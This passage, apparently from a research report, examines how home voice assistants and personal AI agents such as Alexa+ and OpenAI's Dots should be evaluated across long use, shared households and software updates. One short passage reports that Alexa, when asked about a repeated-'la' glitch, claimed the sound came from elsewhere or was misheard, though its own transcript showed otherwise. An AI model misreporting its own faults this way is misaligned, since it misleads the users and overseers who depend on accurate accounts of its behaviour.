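Even harmful dependence could be worth accepting. Suppose she takes every dose when the assistant works and 20% when it doesn't, and it fails on 2% of days. She would take 98.4% of her doses over the year (0.98 × 100% + 0.02 × 20%), far more than the half she took originally. But 2% of a year is about a week, and missing most doses for a week can be dangerous with some medicines. The family would also need another way to find out that a reminder had not come, since nothing would alert them.

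### Agents that buy things and handle correspondence

The personal agents of 2026 take on whole goals. OpenAI introduced its agents, called Dots, at the end of September (Bonifacic, 2026, *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*). A user can tell a Dot to watch an internet bill, and it can flag a price rise and look for a better deal (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Dots can also sign in to websites with stored passwords (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*), and OpenAI plans to give them their own email addresses.

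Meta has a rival agent called Muse. Wilmot (2026) reports in *Alexa+ just got a major free update* that Amazon has extended Alexa+ in the same direction, with a July update that added smart-home controls, connections to other companies' services and payment options.

Users can catch an agent's mistakes mainly when it asks for their approval. In the United States, users approve a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television that drops in price by $300 a few weeks after the user bought it. The Dot notices, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. If the Dot has picked the wrong television, the user can catch the mistake before the request goes out.

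Asking users to approve an agent's actions doesn't show them what it has left out. OpenAI suggests using a Dot to look for apartments that fit a budget. If it wrongly rejects a suitable one, the user has nothing to approve and no reason to search again. OpenAI also describes a Dot helping to rearrange shifts at a volunteer event. If it misreads a volunteer's availability, that volunteer may notice the mistake before the organiser does.

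Long-term evidence on Dots cannot exist yet. By early December 2026, the public had used them for little more than two months, and most subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan had only just received access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz that the limited first release would help the company and its users learn how people use the agents. But Nest owners watched their thermostats closely at first, so the early months may not show how carefully people will supervise an agent after a year.

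Alexa+ is older, so longer studies of it are possible. But the long home studies by Garg and Sengupta and by Senette followed assistants that mostly waited for commands or gave preset reminders, so the studies provide little direct evidence about an assistant that chooses its own steps and spends money.

The thermostat studies suggest that people will gradually check less, though this may depend on the task. Bank statements give people a separate record of purchases, and the users Baughan and colleagues surveyed trusted assistants much less with money than with music. People may therefore keep reading purchase requests carefully but forget about tasks that normally produce no message. If a Dot stops monitoring an internet bill, its user will get no message, just as in a month when the price has not gone up.

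## Several people and one assistant

In most laboratory tests, one participant makes the request, hears the reply and judges the result. At home, these can be different people. For example, a child asks for a song, a parent's account pays for it, and the music wakes a baby in the next room. A tester who checked only whether the right song played would record this as a success.

### Primary users, secondary users and bystanders

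The primary user sets up the assistant and links it to their own account. A secondary user is a resident or visitor who uses an assistant that someone else set up and controls. A bystander, such as a guest chatting on the sofa, is within range of the assistant's microphones or sensors but isn't using it. People can change roles or hold different ones for different devices. The guest becomes a secondary user by asking for a song, and a man who uses his wife's speaker may be the primary user of the thermostat.

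Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub (2018), in *Alexa, Are You Listening?*, asked 17 people with smart speakers to keep a diary for a week and then interviewed them at home. They also interviewed 17 people who had considered buying a speaker and decided against it. On the speakers of that time, each role had roughly these powers:

| | Can see | Can control | Can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary user | Everyone's past requests, usually with recordings | Accounts, settings, linked devices, deletion of recordings | By not buying the speaker, or by removing it |
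| Secondary user | The speaker's light and replies; past requests only with access to the account | Most things the speaker will do for any voice | By muting or unplugging it, perhaps against the owner's wishes |
| Bystander | The light, if they know what it means | Almost nothing without speaking to it | By asking someone to unplug it, keeping quiet or leaving |

Only two of the 17 speaker users were secondary users, and neither knew that the speaker had a mute button, compared with one of the 15 primary users who didn't know. Two people are too few to establish a pattern, but the imbalance in the sample also matters because researchers who recruit people with smart speakers will mostly hear from those who chose them.

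One woman thought that Google Home favoured her husband's phone over hers. Another shared an account with a housemate, while her partner, who had set up the speaker, had his own. Primary users could also listen to other people's requests. One man checked what house sitters had asked while he was away, which he called "a little voyeuristic".

### Talk around a speaker

*Voice Interfaces in Everyday Life* (Porcheron, Fischer and colleagues, 2018) examines what happens when several people are in the room with an assistant. The researchers gave an Amazon Echo to three couples and two families with children for a month. A separate recorder kept the most recent minute of sound in temporary memory. When it detected the wake word, it saved that minute and at least one more. The researchers collected over six hours of audio containing 883 requests and studied how people timed and ordered their talk.

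In one example from the study, a family called the Kents in the paper had owned the speaker for about a week. At dinner on Mother's Day, the mother, Susan, says she would like to play Beat the Intro, a game of guessing songs from their first few seconds. Her son Liam objects, and his father, Carl, reminds him what day it is. Susan tells Liam to keep eating, then tries to start the game again. Her request to Alexa is part of a family discussion about who chooses the entertainment, and she makes it during an argument about vegetables.

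Other people can take over a request. Later in the meal, Susan is trying to open a quiz when her daughter, Emma, says "Alexa". Susan tells her to wait, but Emma raises her voice over Susan's and finishes with "resume music", part of a running joke in which the children make the speaker play music their parents may not want to hear. The music starts, and a log would record a success even though Susan wanted the quiz.

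The family also worked together to repair failed requests. When Susan asked Alexa to "set us a family quiz", it replied that it couldn't find the answer to her question. Emma and Liam each tried a slightly different wording but kept the verb "set", which Alexa probably did not recognise as a command to open a game. Carl left the verb out, then tried "enable family quiz", and Alexa offered them one. If Susan had been alone in a laboratory, success would have depended on her thinking to change the verb.

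People changed how they talked to accommodate the smart speaker. They often fell silent after someone said the wake word, and they treated four or five seconds of silence from Alexa as a failure. But they also talked to each other in the short pause between "Alexa" and the request. Carl once used that pause to ask whether they had the name of the game right. Alexa then misheard the request, though it is unclear whether his question contributed to the error.

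*This is not what we wanted* (Reeves and Porcheron, 2018) describes a New Year's party from the same recordings. Nikos says "Alexa", and after a 2.6-second pause Isabel adds "play some New Year's music". Alexa mishears her and plays instrumental jazz. Isabel tells it "this is not what we wanted", which is also a joke for the others in the room. When Nikos tells Alexa to shut up, she apologises to it on his behalf to tease him for being rude. A program that treated every sentence addressed to Alexa as a request would misinterpret much of this exchange.

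Porcheron and colleagues argue that "conversational interface" is a misleading name for a home assistant, because people use the device within a conversation without treating it as a participant. Language models may have weakened this argument, since they can follow a conversation much better than Alexa could in 2018. But an assistant built on a language model must still determine which remarks are meant for it.

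The study shows that these things happen in homes, but not how often. Porcheron and colleagues chose the Kents' exchanges as vivid examples of methods they found across all five households, and they note that the recordings offer little evidence about long-term use. The recorder also saved audio only if it detected the wake word, so it would have missed anyone who disliked the speaker and avoided it.

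### Conflicts over control

The person who installs a smart home often gains power over the people who live in it. Geeng and Roesner (2019) observed in *Who's In Control?* that residents with more technical skill could use more functions, knew more about what people and devices in the home were doing, and could restrict what others used. This summary comes from *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes* (Zeng and Roesner, 2019), which also cites disputes over thermostat settings.

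Zeng and Roesner built a phone app to reduce such conflicts and tested it for about a month in seven Seattle households, with 19 active participants. The app let residents choose who could use each device, block people from controlling it remotely, or make them ask permission. One woman's husband had accidentally caused confusion when they set up their devices, so she gave him the app's "child" status, which stopped him from changing the settings.

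Most households tried restrictions on using devices in the first few days and then switched to the least restrictive setting. The most common reason they gave was that they trusted each other. Many also wanted to turn off forgotten lights from elsewhere, which a ban on remote control would have prevented. Only one household, a group of roommates, kept its restrictions. They locked the controls for their own bedroom lights, and none of them ever tried to operate someone else's.

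At the first interview, some parents said they wanted to stop their children from switching security cameras on and off, but they never used the app to do it, which a one-hour test would not have shown. They may have found the settings too complicated, or the problem may not have come up.

Zeng and Roesner recruited people interested in smart homes, who probably lived in fairly cooperative households. They held 14 interviews, apparently one with each household at the start and one at the end. If household members answered together, anyone who resented a partner's control could only have said so in front of that partner.

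Voice commands made the app's restrictions easy to avoid. One woman's mother-in-law could control the home through an Amazon Echo without installing the app, which was convenient. But the youngest son, who was too young to have a phone, could do the same. The woman wanted the speaker to recognise his voice so she could limit what he did.

Without such limits, parents have to use cruder methods. One father in Lau and colleagues' study muted the speaker to stop his child from playing with it too much. Another set up a PIN so his daughter couldn't order things by accident. Unlike a PIN, which blocks one kind of request, muting disables voice control for everyone, including a parent who comes in with full hands and wants the lights on.

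Nine of the 17 speaker users said they would unplug the speaker to stop it from listening, before they thought of the mute button. One explained that she knew "how electricity works" but not what the button did behind the scenes. Unplugging also requires no account, which helps secondary users and visitors. But it turns off the speaker for everyone else, so the owner will probably notice and may object.

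Unequal control is most dangerous in an abusive relationship. Zeng and Roesner cite research on abusers who harassed their partners by operating devices remotely and making it look automatic. A person whose lights keep going off may be unable to tell whether the cause is a fault, a routine or their partner. Household permissions offer little protection if the abuser sets them. Zeng and Roesner designed their app for cooperative households and excluded this problem from their study, so their results don't show whether the app would be safe in an abusive home.

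### Accidental activation

Accidental activation means that an assistant starts to listen or act when nobody has addressed it. It can affect anyone within range, including bystanders who don't know the device is there.

In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) reverse-engineered the software of a first-generation Echo to find out how it detects its wake word. A small program on the speaker gives each sound a score between 0 and 1. Above 0.57, the speaker lights up and starts sending audio to Amazon, where a more powerful program checks for the wake word again. While the speaker is playing music or making a call, the threshold drops to 0.43. This presumably helps people interrupt a loud song, but it also makes other speech more likely to activate the speaker.

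If the second check rejects the sound, the speaker stops after sending one or two seconds of audio, including about half a second from before the supposed wake word. If both checks mistake the sound for the wake word, it may send ten seconds or more. Schönherr and colleagues tested 11 speakers from eight manufacturers with television, news and computer-generated phrases that resembled the wake words. They found accidental triggers for every speaker and published more than 1,000 of them.

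Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, measured how often ordinary dialogue activates smart speakers by mistake. They put the speakers in a cabinet that kept out other sounds and played them 134 hours of television from 12 series, about a million words. They ran the experiment twice in the United States and twice in Britain. A camera detected when a speaker lit up, and the researchers used the subtitles to check whether anyone had said the wake word.

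The highest reported rate is 0.95 accidental activations per hour, or 1.43 per 10,000 words. It probably comes from a single series, *The L Word*, because the two figures together imply dialogue at about 111 words a minute, which matches that programme. It cannot be any speaker's average over all 12 series in the American tests, because the worst speaker had 54 distinct activations in 134 hours of material, or about 0.4 per hour. At that rate, three hours of television a day would set off the worst speaker about once a day.

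Most activations were short, but on some devices a tenth lasted at least ten seconds, long enough to record part of a private conversation. The activations were also hard to reproduce. When Dubois and colleagues replayed the clips that had set off a speaker, most of the clips activated it in fewer than a quarter of all runs.

A brief test will miss many triggers that a household will eventually find. If a phrase sets off a speaker one time in five, a tester who plays it once has an 80% chance of noticing nothing. A family that says it ten times a week has an 89% chance of setting off the speaker at least once that week (1 − 0.8¹⁰), assuming each time is independent.

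These measurements are dated, since the speakers and their software are from 2020 or earlier. Rates may also change in a home over time. The Echo speakers reacted less often to some of the same clips about three months later, which could mean Amazon had adjusted its detection. Dubois and colleagues note that their results describe new speakers over a few months, not speakers that people have used for years.

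Six people in Lau and colleagues' study reported accidental activations and found them funny. But 15 of the 17 speaker users in that study were primary users, who could look up what the speaker had recorded and delete it. A visitor would have to realise that the speaker had recorded something and then ask the owner to find and delete the recording.

### Whose preference should the system learn?

In a shared home, it can be impossible to define "the user's preference", which designers often say an assistant should learn. Learning it is a reasonable goal in a test with one participant.

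Suppose Ana sets a rule that heats the living room to 18°C at 6 pm, and her partner, Ben, turns it up to 22°C every evening. The thermostat learns from both of them. It starts with Ana's rule and moves its 6 pm setting a fifth of the way towards each correction:

new setting = old setting + 0.2 × (corrected temperature − old setting)

The setting rises to 18.8°C after one evening, 20.7°C after five and 21.6°C after ten. By then Ben may be warm enough to leave it alone, in which case the log shows overrides falling from one a day to none. The thermostat has learned Ben's preference and erased Ana's rule, although nobody decided that Ben should get his way. From the log, the manufacturer could easily conclude that it has learned the preference of a single user.

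If Ana notices and starts turning the temperature back down to 18°C on alternate evenings, the setting will hover around 20°C, which neither of them has ever chosen. That might still be a fair compromise. But suppose each person's discomfort is the difference between the room temperature and the one they want. For any temperature *T* from 18 to 22°C, their total discomfort is

(*T* − 18) + (22 − *T*) = 4

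Minimising the total therefore gives no reason to choose 20°C over 18°C or 22°C. If the designer squares each difference, so that large ones count for more, the total is 8 at 20°C and 16 at 18°C or 22°C, so 20°C becomes the best choice. In choosing a formula, the designer is also deciding how to weigh one person's discomfort against another's.

Ana and Ben may not disagree. They may have agreed to keep the heating low until somebody gets home, as some of the Californian households with smart thermostats did, and Ben may always get home first. In that case the thermostat has ruined a good arrangement, because it will now heat an empty house whenever he is late. Or Ana may pay the bills and have repeatedly asked Ben to leave the heating alone, or Ben may be ill and need a warm room. The temperature log would look the same in every case, so researchers would have to ask both of them, preferably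 separately.

Knowing who made each change would help. A phone app can link a change to an account, but a dial on the wall usually can't. Smart speakers can use voice profiles, which match a voice to a known person. According to Schönherr and colleagues, in 2020 these profiles gave people personal results, such as their own playlists, but did not determine who could wake the speaker. They also reported that a similar voice or a recording could fool the profiles. A drawback of better identification is that it would give the primary user a record of who turned up the heating.

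With assistants built on language models, the problem extends to anything people say. Alexa+ can store a person's preferences, but the New Year's request came from two people, so an assistant would have to decide whose taste in music it reflected. If the assistant attributes a visitor's remark about not eating meat to the account holder, it could keep suggesting vegetarian dinners for months. HomeLLaMA's 25-day evaluation could not have revealed such mistakes, because each participant used the assistant alone. Testers would need at least two people who want different things, and should also check whether the assistant tells one of them something the other said in private.

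Even a correct record of each person's wishes may apply only in some rooms or at some times. Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues (2026), who studied how people choose to control their smart homes, recommend that evaluations account for differences over time and between places. Ben might want 22°C in the living room in January but not mind a cold bedroom.

### Why the installer's rating is not enough

The easiest person to get a satisfaction score from is the one who installed the system, since that person has the account and usually answers the emails. But the installer also chose the devices, named the lamps and wrote the routines. *We Just Use What They Give Us* distinguishes "pilot users", who add new functions to a smart home, from "passenger users", who don't. Based on interviews, it reports that homes reflected the values of their pilot users, which made it harder for passengers to fit the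 devices into their daily lives.

Suppose the installer rates the system 90 out of 100, while a partner gives it 50, a teenager 70 and a lodger 30. A study that asked only the installer would overstate the household's average of 60 by 30 points. But the average also hides the low score from the lodger, who may be unable to turn on the hall light without calling someone. Researchers should report all four scores and ask about the reasons for the lowest.

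The installer's score can also be too low, because someone who spends their evenings reconnecting lamps may be tired of the system while everyone else enjoys the results.

The installer may also think the early problems are over when in fact the partner has given up on voice commands. In an abusive home, the installer might be satisfied because the system makes it easier to control someone. As a check, researchers can visit when the installer is out and ask the other residents to turn on the lights, change the heating and stop the speaker from listening.

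## When the assistant changes after installation

Manufacturers update assistants over the internet, often without asking the household, so the same speaker may be running different software after a year in a home study. Most laboratory sessions are too short to include an update.

### User, home and system

The users, the home and the system can all change while a household lives with an assistant. Users learn which phrases work, grow older and take up new interests. The home changes when someone buys a lamp, replaces the Wi-Fi router or moves out. The system consists of the speaker's software and everything it depends on elsewhere, including data centres, language models and lamp makers' online services.

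Suppose "turn on the kitchen light" works 95% of the time in March but only 80% in September. A young child may have started giving the command, the family may have bought a second lamp with a similar name, or an update may have changed how the assistant matches names to devices. The assistant's log could look much the same in all three cases.

Rising use is just as ambiguous. On 28 October 2026, Amazon (2026) announced that hundreds of millions of customers were using its new Alexa experiences and talking to Alexa "two to three times more". These customers may well find the new assistant more useful, but some of the increase could be due to novelty. In July, Amazon (2026) had told device makers that customers who upgraded to Alexa+ increased their smart-home engagement by nearly 50% in the first month, when novelty is strongest. Those who upgraded also connected more of their existing devices,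 so their smart-home setups had changed too.

The change to the system could by itself add exchanges. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, joining Alexa+ turns on Follow-Up Mode, which lets people keep talking without repeating the wake word. Failures also add exchanges. Trock (2026), in *4 Of The Weirdest Alexa Habits Users Have Encountered*, describes a user who now has to tell Alexa several times to turn off the lights in the morning.

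Switching a household back to the old version is not an easy way to isolate the effect of the system. According to Amazon's *Cancel Your Alexa+ Subscription*, the device returns to the original Alexa with Follow-Up Mode turned on, so researchers would have to turn that off to restore the earlier conditions, and they could not undo the months people had spent talking to Alexa+.

A better method is to keep some things fixed. Researchers could record a set of requests and play them every few months, both in a laboratory with unchanging equipment and in the family's home, using that home's device names. With invented success rates, the results might be:

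| Requests | March | September | Change | What could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings, in the laboratory | 90% | 94% | +4 | System |
| Recordings, in the home | 88% | 82% | −6 | System or home |
| The family's own requests | 80% | 85% | +5 | System, home or user |

Judging by the family's log alone, the assistant appears to have improved by five points. If the effects are additive, changes in the system added 4 points, changes in the home subtracted 10, and changes in the users' behavior added 11. The family made up for worse conditions in the home, perhaps weaker Wi-Fi, by changing what it asked for or how it phrased its requests.

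These effects aren't always additive, though. If an update fails only with one brand of microwave, this calculation wrongly attributes a fault in the system to the home. Researchers should also record which software version each device was running. A sudden drop on the day of an update suggests a system change, because learning is usually gradual. They need this information for every speaker, since a family may have the new Alexa in the kitchen and the old one in the bedroom. Older models, such as the first two generations of Echo, cannot run Alexa+ and still use the original assistant, according to Amazon's *Compatibility of Alexa+ with Alexa Built-in Devices*.

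### How Alexa+ replaced Alexa

Amazon announced Alexa+ in February 2025 and began releasing it gradually in March. Amazon's *Introducing AI-native SDKs for Alexa+* (2025) promised continued support for the original Alexa and its skills, but said new developer tools would focus on Alexa+. The original Alexa changed too. From 28 March 2025, Alexa devices sent all recordings to the cloud, and people who chose not to save them lost personalised features (The Conversation, 2025).

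Tens of millions of people joined the Alexa+ Early Access programme, according to Amazon (2026). Around the turn of the year, Prime members reported that Amazon had upgraded them automatically. They could go back by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa Plus", according to Android Authority's *Amazon is forcibly upgrading Prime members to Alexa Plus* (2026). TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout* (2026) dates the full US release to 4 February 2026. Alexa+ is free for Prime members and costs everyone else $19.99 a month.

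People who asked for early access wanted a new assistant, so they were likely to use it more. Usage figures from people whom Amazon upgraded automatically better show how the change affects established users, but only if researchers keep counting those who switched back to the old one.

The most detailed account from an established user is Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon's Assistant Desperately Needed* (2025). Its writer, Daniel Wroclawski, had been moving his devices away from Alexa because it had become less reliable. The new version understood his five-year-old son despite the boy's pauses and repeated words. It could carry out several commands at once, and it used a spoken description to create a routine that turned on the garden lights if a camera detected motion at night. Wroclawski began talking to his speakers much more often.

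He also found faults that appeared or disappeared over time. Alexa+ did not recognise his motorised kitchen curtain at first, then weeks later it suddenly did. Image and document uploads did not work when he started. Once they did, Alexa+ correctly recalled his mother's apple pie recipe from a photo, but when he asked again two weeks later, it found the recipe only after extra prompting. Someone who tested Alexa+ for an hour on the first day would have recorded the curtain and the uploads as failures and could not have discovered the later trouble recalling the recipe.

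Other established users lost features that had worked. In an article reposted as Digitpatrox's *How AI broke the smart home in 2025* (2025), the journalist Jennifer Pattison Tuohy describes a coffee machine that no longer ran her routine reliably. Alexa+ gave a different explanation for the failure almost every time. Even so, she chose Alexa+ as her smart-home software of the year. A forum post, *Alexa Plus Warning (August 2025)* (2025), describes a woman whose microwave had worked with Alexa for years. After the upgrade, the assistant replied that it couldn't control microwaves directly and offered to set a timer.

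PiunikaWeb (2025) collected complaints that Alexa+ could not read Kindle books aloud, a feature some people need because of a disability. Aiir, which makes Alexa skills for radio stations, warns in *Skills on Alexa+* that these skills don't appear to work on devices with Alexa+.

These are individual reports, several from people annoyed enough to post them, so they can't show how common the problems are. Many also date from 2025, and Amazon has worked on the assistant since. But in November 2026, Martin Thalberg wrote in mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026) that he had returned to the old Alexa after a week. When he asked for a lamp at a certain brightness, Alexa+ tried to turn up the heating.

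Language models are unpredictable, which helps explain these reports. According to The Star's *Alexa got an AI brain transplant. How smart is it now?* (2025), this unpredictability made Alexa more creative but less reliable. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told Tuohy that older assistants looked for a keyword and then expected one to three more words. A language model has to write a correctly formed command for the device each time, which gives it another chance to make a mistake.

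### A fault that Amazon confirmed

McNeal (2026) reported on 5 October, in *Amazon Alexa won't stop saying 'lalala' and users are creeped out*, that some users had heard Alexa get stuck on the syllable "la" and repeat it for several minutes. By the next day, Amazon had confirmed the fault, saying that it affected a small number of Alexa+ users and that a fix was already being released (PCWPlus, *Percekig csak lalalázott az Alexa, az Amazon már javítja a hibát*). Amazon did not name a cause. Some users blamed a recent update, but nobody has confirmed this.

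One user was discussing a *Star Trek*-inspired area in the virtual world Second Life when Alexa broke off mid-sentence and began repeating a syllable. When asked about it afterwards, Alexa suggested that the sound had come from something else or had been misheard, although the syllables were in its own transcript. PCWPlus also describes an earlier case in June, in which Alexa made noises like breathing and growling while counting. Amazon said on 2 July that it had fixed that fault, which came from the text-to-speech model.

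Testers can easily miss a fault this rare. If it occurred once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations would have only a 1% chance of including it, but customers having 100 million conversations a day would hear it about 100 times a day. The fault also seems to occur only during a conversation, as Schwuchow (2026) notes in *Amazon Alexa+ und der seltsame „lalala“-Bug*, so a list of single commands might never trigger it.

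### Outages, ended services and upkeep

A household can lose a function without any change to the assistant's language model. Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, had an outage on 20 October 2025. On 14 November, Sonos told owners in *Alexa AWS October 20 Outage* (2025) that their speakers might have lost their connection to Alexa, and directed them to instructions for restoring it manually. Sonos closed the incident on 5 December, more than six weeks after the outage. A lost connection could matter much more to someone who relies on spoken medication reminders than to someone who plays music.

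Updates can also disable the device itself. Fortune's *smart home* page lists a report from 25 September 2026 about Samsung customers whose food spoiled after an update stopped their smart fridges from working. In other cases, the cause is unclear. In July 2026, users found that first-generation Echo speakers responded slowly or not at all, according to Android Authority's *Older Amazon Echo speakers are acting up* (2026). Amazon did not answer the publication's request for comment.

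Amazon has also removed functions deliberately. Keverenge (2026) reported in October, in *Amazon is taking away this Alexa feature from Echo speakers*, that owners of four Echo models from 2018 to 2020 can no longer control the AUX input, the socket for a wired music player, by voice. The socket still works, and owners can switch it in the Alexa app. Amazon said very few customers used the voice commands.

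After such changes, someone has to reconnect devices, rename lamps and rebuild routines. The households with smart heating in Loughborough and the Nest owners had to do this kind of upkeep long before Alexa+. With Alexa+, the woman with the microwave had to call Amazon's support line, which eventually passed her to a specialist. Trock reports that when another user asked Alexa to control a lamp, it replied that it couldn't find any of the home's ten smart plugs.

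If each of the 24 devices in a home needs a small repair once every two years, the household has one repair to do every month on average. Laboratory tests leave this work out because they begin with everything connected. Home studies can understate it too, since researchers often install the equipment and set up the accounts themselves. Home studies should record how long each repair takes, who does it, and whether anyone else in the home could have done it.

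### Why a better version can break a home

A test result applies to the version tested. If an assistant succeeds with 83% of weather requests in a four-week study, that is only weak evidence of how the same speaker will perform after its software is replaced. Researchers should therefore publish the software version, or at least the dates of the study. Households have the same problem, because people adapted their phrases and routines to the old version.

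Suppose a family has tried 100 different phrases over the years. The old assistant understood 60 of them, so the family kept those and dropped the other 40. An update understands 80 of the 100, made up of 50 phrases that the family kept and 30 that it dropped:

new successes = old successes − broken + fixed = 60 − 10 + 30 = 80

On a benchmark of all 100 phrases, the score rises from 60% to 80%. But the family now uses only the 60 phrases that worked, so its success rate falls from 100% to 83%. It won't discover that 30 of the other phrases now work unless it retries phrases it gave up on long ago.

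The family's experience is a biased guide to the new version's quality because the family chose phrases that worked well on the old one. Almost any replacement would do worse on those phrases at first. The ten broken phrases are still a loss, particularly if one of them starts a bedtime routine that nobody checks. Dhruv Jain, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told Tuohy that the question is whether the wider range of abilities is worth the lost accuracy. A family that wants only lights and timers could reasonably decide that it isn't, but Wroclawski's son gained an assistant that could understand him.

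### Replaying past requests

A regression is a fault in something that used to work, and software engineers run regression tests to find such faults before release. For a home assistant, the test could replay past requests from households that have agreed to it. Engineers would copy each home's device names, routines and settings into a simulation, so that the test doesn't operate real devices. They would then run every request on the old and new versions and compare the resulting device states.

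Researchers need to run each request several times because language models can respond differently each time. If the new version of an assistant handles a command correctly nine times out of ten, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the problem. Ten runs have a 65% chance of including at least one failure (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

Results should also be reported separately for each home. Suppose one home in 10,000 uses voice commands for the AUX input, and they make up a quarter of its requests. Removing the commands lowers success in that home by up to 25 percentage points. If all homes make equally many requests, overall success falls by only up to 0.0025 points, too little to notice in an average.

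A different result after an update may be an improvement. The woman who learned to say "Cancel the alert" had wanted to report that she had taken her medicine, so an update that made the assistant ask whether she had taken it might serve her better. Engineers can't tell from the final state alone whether a different result is better or worse, so they should show a sample of the differences to the people who made the requests.

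Replay becomes unreliable as soon as the new assistant gives a different reply, because people would then have answered differently. Suppose someone once said "dim the lights", the old Alexa dimmed the living room, and the person added "a bit more". If the new version asks which room they mean, a real person would name the room, but the replay still answers "a bit more", which makes no sense. Engineers can avoid this error by stopping each replay where the replies diverge and starting again at the next separate request. But replay then tests single commands much better than it tests the long conversations that Alexa+ is supposed to improve.

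Old requests also leave out whatever people would try for the first time with a more capable assistant. Engineers can measure that a lamp now takes four seconds to come on, but they can't learn from a recording whether the person would have waited, repeated the command or walked to the switch.

A replay test would also be biased because it would include few of the homes most worried about privacy. People who don't let Amazon save their recordings have none to replay, and others may refuse to share theirs. An update that makes the assistant listen for longer after each reply might be least welcome in these homes.

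## Which problems need months and which need only a real home

A replay test can catch a command that an update has broken without anyone visiting a home or waiting a year. Other problems found in home studies may not have needed a home study either. Laboratory tests can miss problems for several separate reasons: they may be too short, take place outside a real home, involve the wrong people, lack real stakes or include too few trials. Some of these shortcomings are much easier to fix than others.

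### Five things a test can lack

A test is too short if it ends before people, or the assistant's records about them, have had time to change. Among these changes, Long and colleagues list fading novelty, learning, customisation, and placebo effects, in which belief in a tool makes it seem better at first. Researchers usually have to return to the same people to observe such changes, which takes as long as the changes do.

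Testing in a real home adds the noise, the rooms, the household's own devices and the other people who live there. A single visit can include all of these, and a laboratory can imitate some of them. *Was it Worth the Hassle?* (Kjeldskov and Skov, 2014) describes one team that built a living room in a laboratory and another that played street noise through surround sound while participants avoided obstacles projected on the floor.

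A test has the wrong participants if they differ from the eventual users in ways that affect the result. The ChatGPT skill, for example, had mostly young users in the laboratory but older ones at home. Recruiting older adults, or the partners of people who install smart homes, takes more effort than recruiting students, but the test can stay short.

A test has no stakes if participants have nothing to gain or lose from the result, as when someone asks about an invented illness. Testers can raise the stakes by letting people bring their own questions, calendars or shopping lists, as long as mistakes would do no serious harm.

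A test has too few trials if a failure is so rare that it probably won't occur during the session. Making more requests solves this, and a computer can play thousands of recordings overnight.

A home study usually combines several of these conditions, so finding a problem there doesn't show which one mattered. To learn that, researchers have to add one condition and keep the others the same.

### The dispute over field testing

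Researchers in human-computer interaction have argued for more than twenty years about whether it matters where a product is tested. A field test takes place where people would normally use the product, whether at home or elsewhere.

Kjeldskov, Skov and colleagues (2004), in *Is it Worth the Hassle?*, tested a handheld patient record that changed its display according to which room a nurse was in. Six nurses used it in a laboratory furnished like part of a hospital ward, where they carried out set tasks with students acting as patients. Another six used it during their real morning work at a Danish hospital. The researchers found 37 different problems:

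| | Laboratory | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Critical problems | 8 | 7 |
| Serious problems | 18 | 10 |
| Cosmetic problems | 10 | 6 |
| All problems | 36 | 23 |
| Researchers' time | 34 hours | 65 hours |

Kjeldskov and colleagues concluded that field testing adds very little if a laboratory recreates the main features of the setting. But some of the difference between the hospital and laboratory results had little to do with where the tests took place. The hospital sessions averaged 15 minutes, compared with 20 to 40 in the laboratory. None of the hospital nurses happened to use the note-taking function, so its faults could not appear there.

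The laboratory setting may also have caused some of the extra problems found there. All the nurses could use the screen with a finger or a pen, but only those in the laboratory chose the pen, and most of them had trouble finding somewhere to put it between tasks.

The totals also don't show how many people had each problem. All six nurses in the hospital were confused when the display changed by itself as they moved around, but only one of the six in the laboratory was. Both tests count as finding this problem, but a developer who saw only the laboratory test could easily have blamed the nurse instead of the display.

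The only problem found solely at the hospital was that some nurses were unsure whether the system had saved what they entered. Kjeldskov and colleagues link this to real work, where errors could harm patients. If they are right, the laboratory missed the problem because errors there couldn't hurt anyone, and a test on a real ward with the same invented patients might have missed it too.

Nielsen and colleagues (2006) reached the opposite conclusion in *It's Worth the Hassle!* According to Voit, Mayer and colleagues (2019) in *Online, VR, AR, Lab, and In-Situ*, the field test revealed problems with mental effort and interaction style that did not appear in the laboratory. The participants were apprentices at a technical school, who sat at a table in the laboratory. The "field" was a school warehouse that resembled a workplace.

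Kjeldskov and Skov object that this warehouse was a controlled simulation, much like the imitation ward in the 2004 study. The two studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. In both, a realistic imitation of a workplace revealed many problems, although one team called it a laboratory and the other the field.

*Why It's Worth the Hassle* (Rogers et al., 2007) argues, without running a direct comparison, that laboratory measures fail to capture the complexity of real settings, where even the time of year can change people's experience. This clearly applies to heating, since a test in July won't show how a family uses its thermostat in January. But researchers could cover both seasons by visiting some homes in July and others in January, without following anyone for six months.

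Kjeldskov and Skov later reviewed 153 works that cited the 2004 study. Sixteen compared laboratory and field tests directly, but none tried to replicate the original. The results conflicted. One team, with 20 people in each setting, found no difference in the number of problems, while another found more problems on a train than at a table. Other teams ran their field tests in places such as shops, a sports stadium and the area just outside a research centre.

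Kjeldskov and Skov conclude that researchers should ask when and how to go into the field, not whether to. They call for longer studies with less control by researchers, and they reject comparing methods by the number of usability problems found, although their own 2004 study did so. Their review covers only works that cited that study, so it may have missed other comparisons. Still, the teams were comparing such different things that there is good reason to doubt any general verdict on field testing. Most of these tests were short, so the dispute is mainly about where to test and provides little evidence about how long studies should last.

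### The same devices tested in five ways

Voit and colleagues came closer to testing whether a real home matters. They studied four household objects that used coloured light to show their state: a saucer for the temperature of a drink, a stand for how full the salt and pepper mills were, a plant pot for the water level, and a loudspeaker for the volume. They divided 60 participants equally among an online survey with videos, virtual reality, augmented reality, a laboratory and the participants' own homes. In the laboratory and the homes, a researcher secretly controlled the lights.

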